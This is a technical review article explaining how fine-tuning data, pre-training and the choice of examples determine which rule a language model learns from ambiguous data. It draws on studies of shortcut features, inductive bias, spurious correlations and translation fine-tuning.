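# How fine-tuning data shapes what a language model takes a task to be

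## What is a learned interpretation of a task?

Developers usually train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples of the task they want it to do. Those examples often fit more than one interpretation of the task, and the fine-tuned model may learn one that nobody intended.

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from machine translation. A model asked to translate the English phrase "cats suffer night blindness" into Chinese rendered "suffer" as 遭受, a literal equivalent that Chinese speakers do not normally use for having a disease. When asked to polish the translation, the model used 患上, the ordinary verb for falling ill with something. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data led to the literal choice. Whatever the cause, the model could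 produce the natural verb but did not do so when asked to translate.

### What the training loss rewards

In the first stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this exercise and changes the material to pairs of a prompt and a desired response, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes. For one pair, with prompt $x$ and response tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimises

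$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to one target token, given the prompt and the earlier target tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, used this loss to fine-tune a translation model, ALMA. Their prompt held the instruction and the source sentence, and neither added terms to the sum. Only the tokens of the human translation counted.

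Suppose a model has reached the verb in the cat sentence and gives 患上 a probability of 0.6, 遭受 0.3 and all other tokens a combined 0.1, while the human translation in the training data has 遭受. (The numbers are invented, and each verb counts as one token.) The loss at this position is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. As Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, the training target gives probability 1 to the token in the data and 0 to every other token. The gradient on each token's score is the model's probability minus the target, so it is −0.7 for 遭受 and +0.6 for 患上. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of 遭受, the literal verb. It lowers the score of 患上, the natural verb, more than that of any other token, because the model gave 患上 the most probability. This calculation doesn't depend on whether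 患上 would have been an equally good or better translation. Xie and colleagues point out that the token in the data is rarely the only valid continuation.

The same step changes weights that the model uses on every other input. The change might amount to learning "use 遭受 for night blindness", "use 遭受 wherever the English has *suffer*", or "put a literal equivalent in place of each source word". Any of these rules would reproduce the target, and the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives the targets, whichever rule it follows.

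### Red squares and blue circles

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that sees only red squares and blue circles in training. Let every red square have the label A and every blue circle the label B. Nothing in the labels settles whether colour or shape matters. Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of object, and the training data fix the label for two of them. The other two are free, so four different rules fit the data perfectly:

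| Rule for giving label A | Red square (training) | Blue circle (training) | Blue square | Red circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is red | A | B | B | A |
| It is a square | A | B | A | B |
| It is red and a square | A | B | B | B |
| It is red or a square | A | B | A | A |

The red squares and blue circles are ambiguous examples because they fit all the candidate rules. A blue square is a disambiguating example because a classifier that goes by colour gives it a B, while one that goes by shape gives it an A. One such example is not enough if other rules are possible. The rule "red or a square" also gives the blue square an A, and only a red circle distinguishes that rule from the shape rule. Disambiguating examples can be used in testing, to reveal which rule a model has learned, or in training, to exclude unwanted rules. One way to find them is active learning, in which the model's uncertainty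 determines which examples people label.

This situation is generally called task ambiguity, which *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) defines as more than one task being consistent with the instructions or examples. The paper distinguishes this from a clear task with an ambiguous input. For example, asking whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone" is a clear task, but the sentence lacks the information needed to answer. One of the paper's test sentences, "The duck is in the canyon", is easy to understand, but it mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so a label attached to it could refer to either.

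A task here is any function from inputs to outputs, as in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023). Sorting by colour and sorting by shape are therefore two tasks, even if a developer has one dataset and one name for both. One of the paper's examples is a reader who likes articles about tennis. The reader may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve, and a handful of liked articles can fit either interest.

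Arithmetic training data can also fit two rules equally well. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, on 200 problems in which a function takes two numbers and returns a third. In every training example, both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" gave the correct answer. The rules give different answers on new pairs such as 17 and 5, where the first gives 19 and the second gives 3. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 65.3% of the model's answers followed the first rule and 34.7% followed the second.

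That result is ambiguous in another way. The first number was in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so the model might have learned "add 2 to the Chinese number", regardless of position. Gao and colleagues report identical scores for the position rules and the corresponding script rules after ordinary SFT, so those scores do not distinguish them.

Most real datasets are less evenly balanced than these. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that Tamkin and colleagues used in the active-learning experiments, 95% of the land birds in the training set appear against land and 95% of the waterbirds against water. A classifier that used only the background would still get 95% of the training labels right. The other 5% fit the intended rule but not the background rule, and whether so few examples are enough has to be tested. Sometimes the data favour the wrong rule. *Underspecification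 Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had put around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect something the doctors knew that the rest of the picture doesn't show, so the best predictor on such data has to use it, and more data of the same kind would not help.

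The background and ink rules are both shortcuts, meaning they fit the training data but fail when they disagree with the intended rule. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because a test set with the same make-up as the training set also contains only red squares and blue circles, so all four rules in the table score 100%. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data that resembles the training data. They found that such models can behave very differently when the inputs change.

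### A definition by behaviour

A learned interpretation of a task is the rule a fine-tuned model follows for that task, as shown by its outputs on inputs where the candidate rules disagree. The word "interpretation" does not imply understanding or intent. Even a linear classifier with one weight for colour and one for shape has a learned interpretation in this sense. If it was trained to separate red squares from blue circles, its output on a blue square shows whether it classifies by colour or by shape.

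*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) turns the idea into a number. It concerns in-context learning, where the examples stand in the prompt and the weights do not change, but the measure needs only a model's outputs and so works after fine-tuning as well. Take two rules, $h_1$ and $h_2$, for a task with two labels. Collect test inputs on which the rules always disagree, with the labels evenly balanced under each. The accuracy on $h_1$ is the share of inputs where the model's answer $f(x)$ equals $h_1(x)$:

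$$h_1\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h_1(x)]$$

With only two labels, an answer that departs from one rule must agree with the other, so the two accuracies add up to 1. An accuracy near 1 or 0 shows that the model closely follows one of the rules, and 0.5 shows that it does not strongly favor either. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to end up with one rule when several fit the data equally well.

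Such a neat count isn't possible for translation, because a sentence has many possible renderings and an output may follow neither of two candidate rules. But the same logic applies. "Cats suffer night blindness" helps show which rule a translation model follows because its literal and natural renderings differ. A sentence whose literal rendering is also the natural one doesn't help. The definition must also include the prompt, because the model in the opening case followed one rule under "translate" and another under "polish".

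### Missing ability, random error and forgetting

A wrong output is weak evidence of a learned interpretation until more ordinary explanations have been ruled out. One is that the model may be unable to do better, which can be tested by changing the request while keeping the desired output the same. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. It also requires the behaviour to survive small changes of wording, so one lucky prompt does not count. The natural verb in the night-blindness case was latent by this standard if the improvement holds across many sentences. Success under any prompt shows that the ability exists, but failure under every prompt tried may only mean that nobody found the right one. Success at polishing also doesn't show how well the model could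 write the natural version in one pass, because polishing starts from a draft.

Because of random error, tests need to be repeated both on new inputs of the same kind and over new training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pre-trained language model, on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary development data, all the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences with subject and object swapped, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A copy that scores 0% on yes-or-no questions is consistently following a wrong rule, since guesses would be right about half the time. Because the copies varied this much, a single run can establish what one model learned but provides little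 evidence of what the data teach in general. Similarly, the 65–35 split in the arithmetic experiment, taken alone, could come from one model that mixes two rules or from several training runs that settled on different ones.

The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning erased an ability the model once had. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, and it scored at least 96% on the other half. Facts about one half can't teach the other, so a model that had lost the knowledge should have scored near zero.

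Recovery can happen even without old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on new facts alone and saw its recall of old facts collapse, partly return, and then decline slowly and lastingly. An accuracy score taken at the low point before the recovery would have suggested that the old facts had been erased. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much sooner suppression occurs than real loss. They pre-trained small models on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that lacked half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing constructions, but for orders of magnitude more training steps they could still use them when they appeared in the context. The time to suppression was inversely proportional to the learning rate (the size of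 each training step), and the time to real loss was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would thus double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to real loss.

Xu and colleagues found that one model's English–Russian translations scored highest on an automatic quality measure with 10,000 to 100,000 training pairs, and scored lower with 20 million. They concluded that the extra data had washed out the model's existing knowledge, partly because a model trained from scratch on the 20 million pairs scored about the same. Erasure would explain the similar scores, but suppression could too, and testing whether the knowledge can be recovered would help to decide between them.

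Passing the recovery test does not prove a learned interpretation either. It shows that the model still has the knowledge, but the model may be failing to access it without any consistent pattern. Only disambiguating inputs can show that the outputs follow some other rule.

Most of the evidence comes from three lines of research. In machine translation, researchers vary the reference translations, the human versions used as correct answers in training or scoring. They then look for translationese, wording that follows the source language and sounds unnatural to native readers. Classification research has cleaner tests, because the experimenter can write down the competing rules and build inputs for which the rules give different answers. The candidate rules are hardest to list in the third line, instruction tuning, which is SFT on many tasks phrased as requests. The model may also learn a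 format, a tone or a whole manner of responding from the examples, along with the tasks.

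## What decides which rule a model learns from ambiguous examples?

Which rule a model learns depends largely on how easily the pre-trained model can pick up each candidate feature and how many fine-tuning examples contradict the unwanted rule. The main evidence dates from 2020 and 2021 and comes from models that are tiny by 2026 standards. Later work has extended this account to reinforcement learning and modeled it mathematically, but there are still few tests on large language models.

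The account began with a puzzle about why many fine-tuned copies of BERT relied on word overlap to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They accepted "the lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "the doctor visited the lawyer", a type of trap from the HANS test set. Yet *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that small classifiers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also contained evidence against the shortcut, since about 10% of the examples with heavy word overlap had a label that contradicted it.

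### Extractability and evidence

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to two yes-or-no features of a sentence. The target feature $t$ always determines the label. The spurious feature $s$ usually occurs together with $t$ in training but has no necessary connection with the label. Sentences then come in four kinds: both features, neither, $s$ only and $t$ only. An $s$-only sentence has the label 0, so it counts against using $s$. The measure of evidence is the share of such sentences in the training data $D$:

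$$s\text{-only rate} = \frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

Extractability is how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature, starting from the pre-trained model. The measure is minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the feature's labels when both sides already have the sentences. The sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels at one bit each, trains a classifier on them, uses its predictions to compress the next block, retrains on everything sent so far, and continues:

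$$\text{MDL} = n_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{sentences in block } i+1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ is the classifier trained on the first $i$ of them. A label that the classifier gives a probability of 0.5 takes one bit to encode, and a label at 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore has a low MDL. The ratio MDL($s$)/MDL($t$) gives the relative extractability of the target, and a ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract than $s$.

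The first experiments used no pre-trained model at all. Lovering and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the spurious feature, which cost about 0.4 kilobits. They tried four targets:

| Target feature | MDL of the target (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 |
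| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 |

(The last two values exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send 200,000 labels uncompressed because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted and made confident mistakes.) An $s$-only rate of 0.1% was enough to bring the error to zero when the target was "contains a 1", but when the target was "first equals last", the network kept using the number 2 even when much of the training data contradicted it.

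An easy feature can also slow the learning of a harder one. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that spurious features do this to the intended feature even with unlimited data, and that the delay can be substantial when the spurious feature is only slightly simpler. The networks kept the spurious feature in their representations even after learning the intended one well.

For the language experiments, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. One target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and one of the spurious features paired with it was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. The fine-tuning sets started with 2,000 examples and had $s$-only rates from 0% to 50%. For each dataset and model, they compared the lowest rate at which the model reached an F-score above 0.99 with the relative extractability of the target.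 The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a model of the same design with more pre-training), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer $s$-only examples a model tended to need. For the pairs with the highest relative extractability, the models needed no $s$-only examples and ignored the spurious feature even though it predicted every training label.

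This is good evidence that extractability predicts which feature a model will use, but Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish causation. The measure is also closer to the outcome it predicts than the word "extractability" suggests. Because the MDL classifiers could change all of the model's weights, it captures how fast the model learns a feature in isolation. The experiments then test whether that speed predicts which of two competing features the model uses.

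The language experiments also can't distinguish a model that learned $t$ from one that learned "$t$ and $s$ together". Sentences with the target feature $t$ but not $s$ were hard to write, so neither the training nor the test sets included any. Both models would have scored equally well, just as "red" and "red and a square" both fit the red squares and blue circles.

### Linguistic rules against surface rules

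Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, asked when in pre-training a model begins to favour grammatical rules over rules about the surface of the text. Their dataset, MSGS (the Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic features include whether the sentence has an adjective and whether it has an irregular past-tense verb. The surface features include sentence length, whether the sentence contains "the" and whether it is in title case.

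One task pairs "the main verb ends in *-ing*" with "the sentence contains *the*". These simplified sentences have the same pattern:

| Sentence | Use | Label by main verb | Label by "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those cats who eat the mice are purring. | Training | 1 | 1 |
| Those cats who are eating mice purr. | Training | 0 | 0 |
| Those cats who eat mice are purring. | Test | 1 | 0 |
| Those cats who are eating the mice purr. | Test | 0 | 1 |

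Every sentence has an *-ing* form somewhere, so a model has to find the main verb to use the linguistic rule. Memorising the training set does not help, because the test sentences in MSGS come from different templates and, where a task depends on particular words, such as irregular verbs, the test uses new ones.

Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each of the 13 models on the 20 ambiguous tasks at four levels of disambiguating data (none, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%), and on nine control tasks with one feature each. They used three learning rates, for a total of 3 × (20 × 4 + 9) = 267 runs per model and 3,471 in all.

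The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic labels on the disambiguating test. If $TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of correct 1s and 0s, and $FP$ and $FN$ the numbers of wrong 1s and 0s, then

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A score of 1 means that the model always follows the linguistic rule, and −1 means that it always follows the surface rule, since the two rules disagree on every test sentence. A score of 0 means that it favours neither. If the test has 500 sentences of each label and the model follows the linguistic rule on 400 of each, the score is (400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / 500², or 0.6. A model that had learned to require both features would label every test sentence 0, because none has both. The formula's denominator would then be zero, and the usual convention sets the score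 to 0. MSGS can therefore distinguish this combined rule from the linguistic one, which the language datasets of Lovering and colleagues could not.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

A model that cannot detect irregular verbs can only go by title case, so its score would not show which feature it prefers. The control tasks check for this. In each one, only a single feature predicts the label, so a model that does well must be able to represent that feature. Most models scored close to the maximum, including many with little pre-training, but models pre-trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on the tasks about adjectives and about one syntactic construction. Warstadt and colleagues left out of the main comparison any combination of model and learning rate that scored below 0.7 on the relevant control.

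The models that passed still mostly chose the surface rule when the data allowed both. With no disambiguating examples, only RoBERTa-base leaned towards linguistic rules, and even it often went by the surface. Replacing a small share of the training data with sentences that fit only the linguistic rule changed the outcome, and more pre-training reduced the share needed:

| Words of pre-training | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
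|---|---|
| 1 million | The shift was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Already under way at 0% |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early in pre-training but learn to prefer them much later. In the terms of Lovering and colleagues, a control task shows that a feature is extractable, but preference depends on how extractable it is compared with its rival, so a model can pass the control task and still prefer the rival feature.

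The size of the preference varied with the pair of features. Most models ignored sentence length even without disambiguating examples, but they strongly favoured title case over linguistic features. Without such examples, RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually chose the linguistic rule over the presence of "the". The last row of the table calls for some caution because RoBERTa-base is a single model, and its pre-training text included news and web pages that the other twelve models' text did not.

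### Ten examples in ten thousand

A few examples can be enough to decide which rule a model learns. In the task that pairs irregular past-tense verbs with title case, 9,990 of the 10,000 training sentences fit both rules and ten (0.1%) fit only the verb rule. Each of those ten either has an irregular past-tense verb in ordinary capitalization and is labeled 1, or is in title case without such a verb and is labeled 0. With those ten in the training set, RoBERTa-base learned the verb rule.

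Ten examples can outweigh the other 9,990 because those 9,990 also fit the verb rule perfectly. A classifier that uses only capitals does best by giving a probability of 0.999 to the label that title case predicts, since that label is right 99.9% of the time. Each of the 9,990 ordinary sentences then adds −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, to the training loss, for a total of about 10. Each of the ten exceptions adds −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, for a total of about 69. The ten exceptions therefore account for 87% of the remaining loss, and the classifier can't reduce that loss any further using capitals alone.

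A model could bring the loss close to zero either by learning the verb rule or by keeping the title-case rule and memorising ten exceptions. The loss alone doesn't determine which solution the model learns, so pre-training can influence the result. The models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 exceptions before they reliably learned the verb rule. The models pre-trained on 1 million words eventually stopped using the title-case rule but never learned the verb rule, so evidence against a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the intended rule.

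A 0.1% share can't be assumed to have the same effect in other datasets. It amounts to ten examples here, two in Lovering and colleagues' language datasets, and 200 in their number sequences. Neither group varied dataset size separately from the share, so it is unclear which matters more.

### What else creates a preference

A model can also acquire a linguistic preference without more text. In the BabyLM Challenge, teams pre-train models on small collections of text meant to be closer to what a child hears and reads. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the MSGS scores were mostly negative, as the results of Warstadt and colleagues would predict for so little data. But ELC-BERT, which has a modified architecture, had high positive scores on average, sometimes well above those of the much larger Llama 2. Another model, Contextualizer, also did well, and the paper credits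 both architecture and the planned ordering of training material.

The kind of text matters as well. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small Transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary verb to the front gives the right question. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the main-verb rule gives a grammatical question. All the question examples in training were ambiguous, and Qin and colleagues kept them the same throughout. They varied a side task in which the model copied statements.

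All 50 training runs failed to learn the main-verb rule when the copied statements had no clause between subject and verb, but the models strongly favoured the rule when every copied statement had such a clause. Copied statements don't show how to form a question, but those with the extra clause require the model to predict verbs whose subjects are several words back, which a model that relies on neighbouring words does badly. Large text collections contain many such sentences, so pre-training may have a similar effect. However, these models had a vocabulary of only 72 words and no separate fine-tuning stage.

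With mixed copying data, the rule a model learned depended on its random starting point. Some runs settled at either 0% or 100% on the disambiguating test, while others swung between the two rules during training. All runs had perfect accuracy on ordinary test questions.

### Reinforcement learning and larger models

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes those with a high reward more likely. With no target text to copy, it was unclear whether the same two factors would matter. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-2 on film reviews in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. In one task, each prompt began with a rating. The model earned a reward for positive text if the rating was above 6 out of 10 and for negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review"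 in front of the rating.

When training included no evidence against the spurious features, the models scored higher on disambiguating prompts in tasks where the target feature was relatively easy to extract. Harder targets needed more prompts containing only the spurious feature ($s$-only prompts), with required shares of 1%, 5% and 50% in three tasks ordered from easiest to hardest. Results on prompts with only the target feature were mixed, and the extra evidence didn't improve them in most tasks. Some models may therefore have learned that the spurious feature was not enough without learning that the target feature was. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so their results describe only training that broadly succeeded.

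The results for larger models are less clear-cut. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. In one dataset the correct answers contained an irrelevant date, and in another every correct answer to an arithmetic problem lay between 1 and 5. They fine-tuned 162 models in total, comparing SFT with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from judgements of better and worse responses.

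Raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but not always. The largest drop came in a question-answering task where the correct response to every spurious example was "no answer". In arithmetic, accuracy changed little and sometimes rose. Supervised fine-tuning did better than the preference methods on most question-answering tasks but worse on arithmetic.

These results fit the two-factor account only loosely and don't test it directly. Shuieh and colleagues did not measure extractability. Even their 90% condition left 10% of the data without the pattern, ten times the largest share Warstadt and colleagues used, which may partly explain why some models held up. Accuracy on the main task also doesn't show which rule a model follows, because a model can add a needless date to a correct answer.

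Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for written medical cases, some of which included an early suggestion that added no clinical evidence. The suggestion was right in 70% of those training cases. After plain fine-tuning, the model chose correctly in 65.8% of test cases without a suggestion, but in only 37.0% when the same cases included a misleading one.

30% of the training cases with a suggestion contradicted the shortcut, and this still wasn't enough. The two-factor account would explain this by the fact that a suggested diagnosis is easy to read off, while working out the right one from symptoms is hard. It would also explain why the same model split 65–35 between two arithmetic rules that were about equally simple. Both explanations are guesses until someone measures how easily the model can extract these features, and some of the deference to suggestions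 may have been in the model before fine-tuning.

### A theory of the pre-trained preference

The studies above show that pre-training affects which rule wins, but not how. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked this out exactly for a very simple network. It computes a weighted sum of its input features, and each coefficient is built from products of first-layer weights $w$ and output weights $v$:

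$$f(x) = \sum_d \beta_d x_d, \qquad \beta_d = v_d^+ w_d^+ - v_d^- w_d^-$$

The plus and minus paths allow a coefficient to have either sign. Pre-training produces coefficients $\hat\beta_{PT,d}$. In the theory, the output weights are then reset to a fixed size $\gamma$ before fine-tuning, and the two paths are balanced so that the network's output starts at zero. This erases the pre-trained coefficients, but the first-layer weights still reflect their sizes.

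When the fine-tuning examples are ambiguous, many sets of coefficients fit them perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that training ends at the set with the smallest total penalty $\sum_d q_{k_d}(\beta_d)$, where

$$q_k(z) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^z \text{arcsinh}\left(\frac{2u}{\sqrt{k}}\right) du$$

$$\sqrt{k_d} = 2c(1+\lambda)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (\hat\beta_{PT,d}/c)^2}\right) + \gamma^2$$

Here $c$ is the overall size of the weights at the start of pre-training, and $\lambda$, which lies between −1 and 1, is positive if the first layer started out larger and negative if the output layer did. For coefficients that are small compared with $\sqrt{k}$, the penalty is roughly $z^2/(2\sqrt{k})$. A feature with a large pre-trained coefficient has a large $k$, so the penalty for using it again is small.

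Suppose two features always have the same value in the fine-tuning data, and the label equals that value. Any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the data equally well, so the penalty determines which pair the network learns. In one limit of the theory, the penalty becomes $\sum_d \beta_d^2/|\hat\beta_{PT,d}|$. If pre-training gave the features coefficients of 4 and 1, this penalty is smallest when the new coefficients are 0.8 and 0.2. On a disambiguating input where the first feature is 1 and the second is −1, the output is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the network mostly follows the feature that was stronger in pre-training.

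Pre-training doesn't always have this influence. If $c$ or $\gamma$ is very large, the penalty becomes the ordinary sum of squares, and the same network would settle on 0.5 and 0.5. If $\lambda$ is close to −1 and $\gamma$ is close to 0, the penalty is the sum of absolute values, which favours few features but also doesn't depend on pre-training. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network can't have both the strongest reliance on pre-trained features and the strongest preference for few features. An intermediate setting gives some of each, and it works best when the new task needs only a small part of what the network learned in pre-training.

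The theory makes strong assumptions. The network is linear in its inputs, and training runs in infinitely small steps until the error is zero. The predictions about accuracy on new data also assume random inputs and a very large number of features, and they rely on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Anguita and colleagues tested some of the theory's consequences on an image classifier pre-trained on 98 classes of pictures and fine-tuned on two more. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as predicted, though the trend was not perfectly regular. They also ran small Transformers on modular addition. None of these experiments involved a language model, but the theory offers a mechanism that could produce the correlations Lovering and colleagues found. It also suggests that two models with the same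 pre-training data could have different preferences because their weights started at different sizes.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A model can also face ambiguous examples in its prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* tested this in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3. One, davinci, had only been pre-trained, while the other, text-davinci-002, had also been instruction-tuned. Each prompt contained 16 examples labelled 0 or 1. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were all favourable film reviews and those labelled 0 were all unfavourable restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic.

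Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length, punctuation and other alternatives. They differed when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage of answers on disambiguating inputs that followed a competing feature instead of the logical relation:

| Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9 | 28.7 |
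| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1 | 39.5 |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3 | 27.3 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9 | 34.7 |
| Word overlap between the sentences | 69.5 | 39.2 |

The instruction-tuned version favoured the logical relation in all five comparisons, but never by more than about 73 to 27. A written instruction to use the competing feature raised the share of its answers that used that feature by an average of 24.2 percentage points across all the tasks, while the same instruction lowered davinci's share by 2.4 points.

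Disambiguating examples had a weaker effect in prompts than in the RoBERTa experiments, where ten in the fine-tuning set were enough to give RoBERTa-base the verb rule. When eight of the 16 examples in the prompt supported only the competing feature, text-davinci-002 followed that feature in about 52% of cases on average, up from 30.5%. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but fine-tuning also went through its ten examples five times and changed the weights each time.

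Instruction tuning is the obvious explanation for the difference between the two versions of GPT-3, but their pre-training data also differed. If the instruction-tuning data included similar tasks, text-davinci-002 may have reproduced the labels it learned for them, without having any general preference for meaning over surface features.

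## How do language direction and noise change what a model takes translation to be?

Large language models pick up some ability to translate during pre-training, so a small fine-tuning set mainly shows the model that translation is the task. If all the translation pairs in the set share a feature, such as English output, the model can learn that feature as part of the task. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this by varying the number of pairs, the direction of translation and the quality of the source and target text. Most of the experiments used Llama-2 7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters.

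### Thirty-two sentence pairs

Zhu and colleagues started from 74,623 sentence pairs from WMT, a yearly translation competition. The pairs matched English with Czech, German, Japanese, Russian or Chinese, in both directions, and each came with one of 31 differently worded instructions that named the target language. The main score was COMET, which uses a trained model to compare a translation with the source and a human reference, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

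After training on 32 translation pairs, three or four per direction, Llama-2 7B matched or beat three general instruction-tuned models of its size (Vicuna, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2's own chat version) on average over 11 directions. Going from 32 pairs to 1,024 added about 2 COMET points, and the remaining 73,000 or so pairs added only 0.5. Mistral 7B and Llama-2 13B followed a similar trend. For translation into Chinese and Japanese, however, training on 32 or 64 pairs gave a lower COMET score than putting a single example in the prompt.

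Thirty-two sentences are too few to teach a model Czech or Japanese, so the skill must have come from pre-training. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis that fine-tuning mostly teaches a format for using abilities a model already has. Zhu and colleagues also trained on 1,024 sentence pairs in English–Icelandic or English–Hausa. Icelandic and Hausa are almost absent from Llama-2's pre-training text. The model improved only modestly at translating those languages, and its output often strayed far from the meaning of the source. But it translated between English and the languages it knew better about as well as a model trained on English–German pairs. The Icelandic and Hausa pairs were enough for the model to identify the task, even though it learned little of either language from them.

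In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) got a pre-trained model to translate without fine-tuning. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, they studied attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. One small set of heads mattered for choosing the output language, and a largely separate set for keeping the meaning. The researchers recorded the average output of these heads while the model translated with examples in its prompt, then added those outputs to the model's activations when the prompt contained only a source sentence. Doing this for about 1% of the heads of each kind produced translations about as good as those from a written instruction.

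### Training only into English

To test direction, Zhu and colleagues trained six versions of Llama-2 7B, each on 1,024 pairs in a single direction. Two versions were trained only to translate into English, one from German and one from Chinese. When translating into English from all five languages, they scored at least 98.6% as high on COMET as a model trained on the same number of pairs from all ten directions. Their scores fell sharply when they translated out of English, and they often repeated the English source even though the prompt asked for another language.

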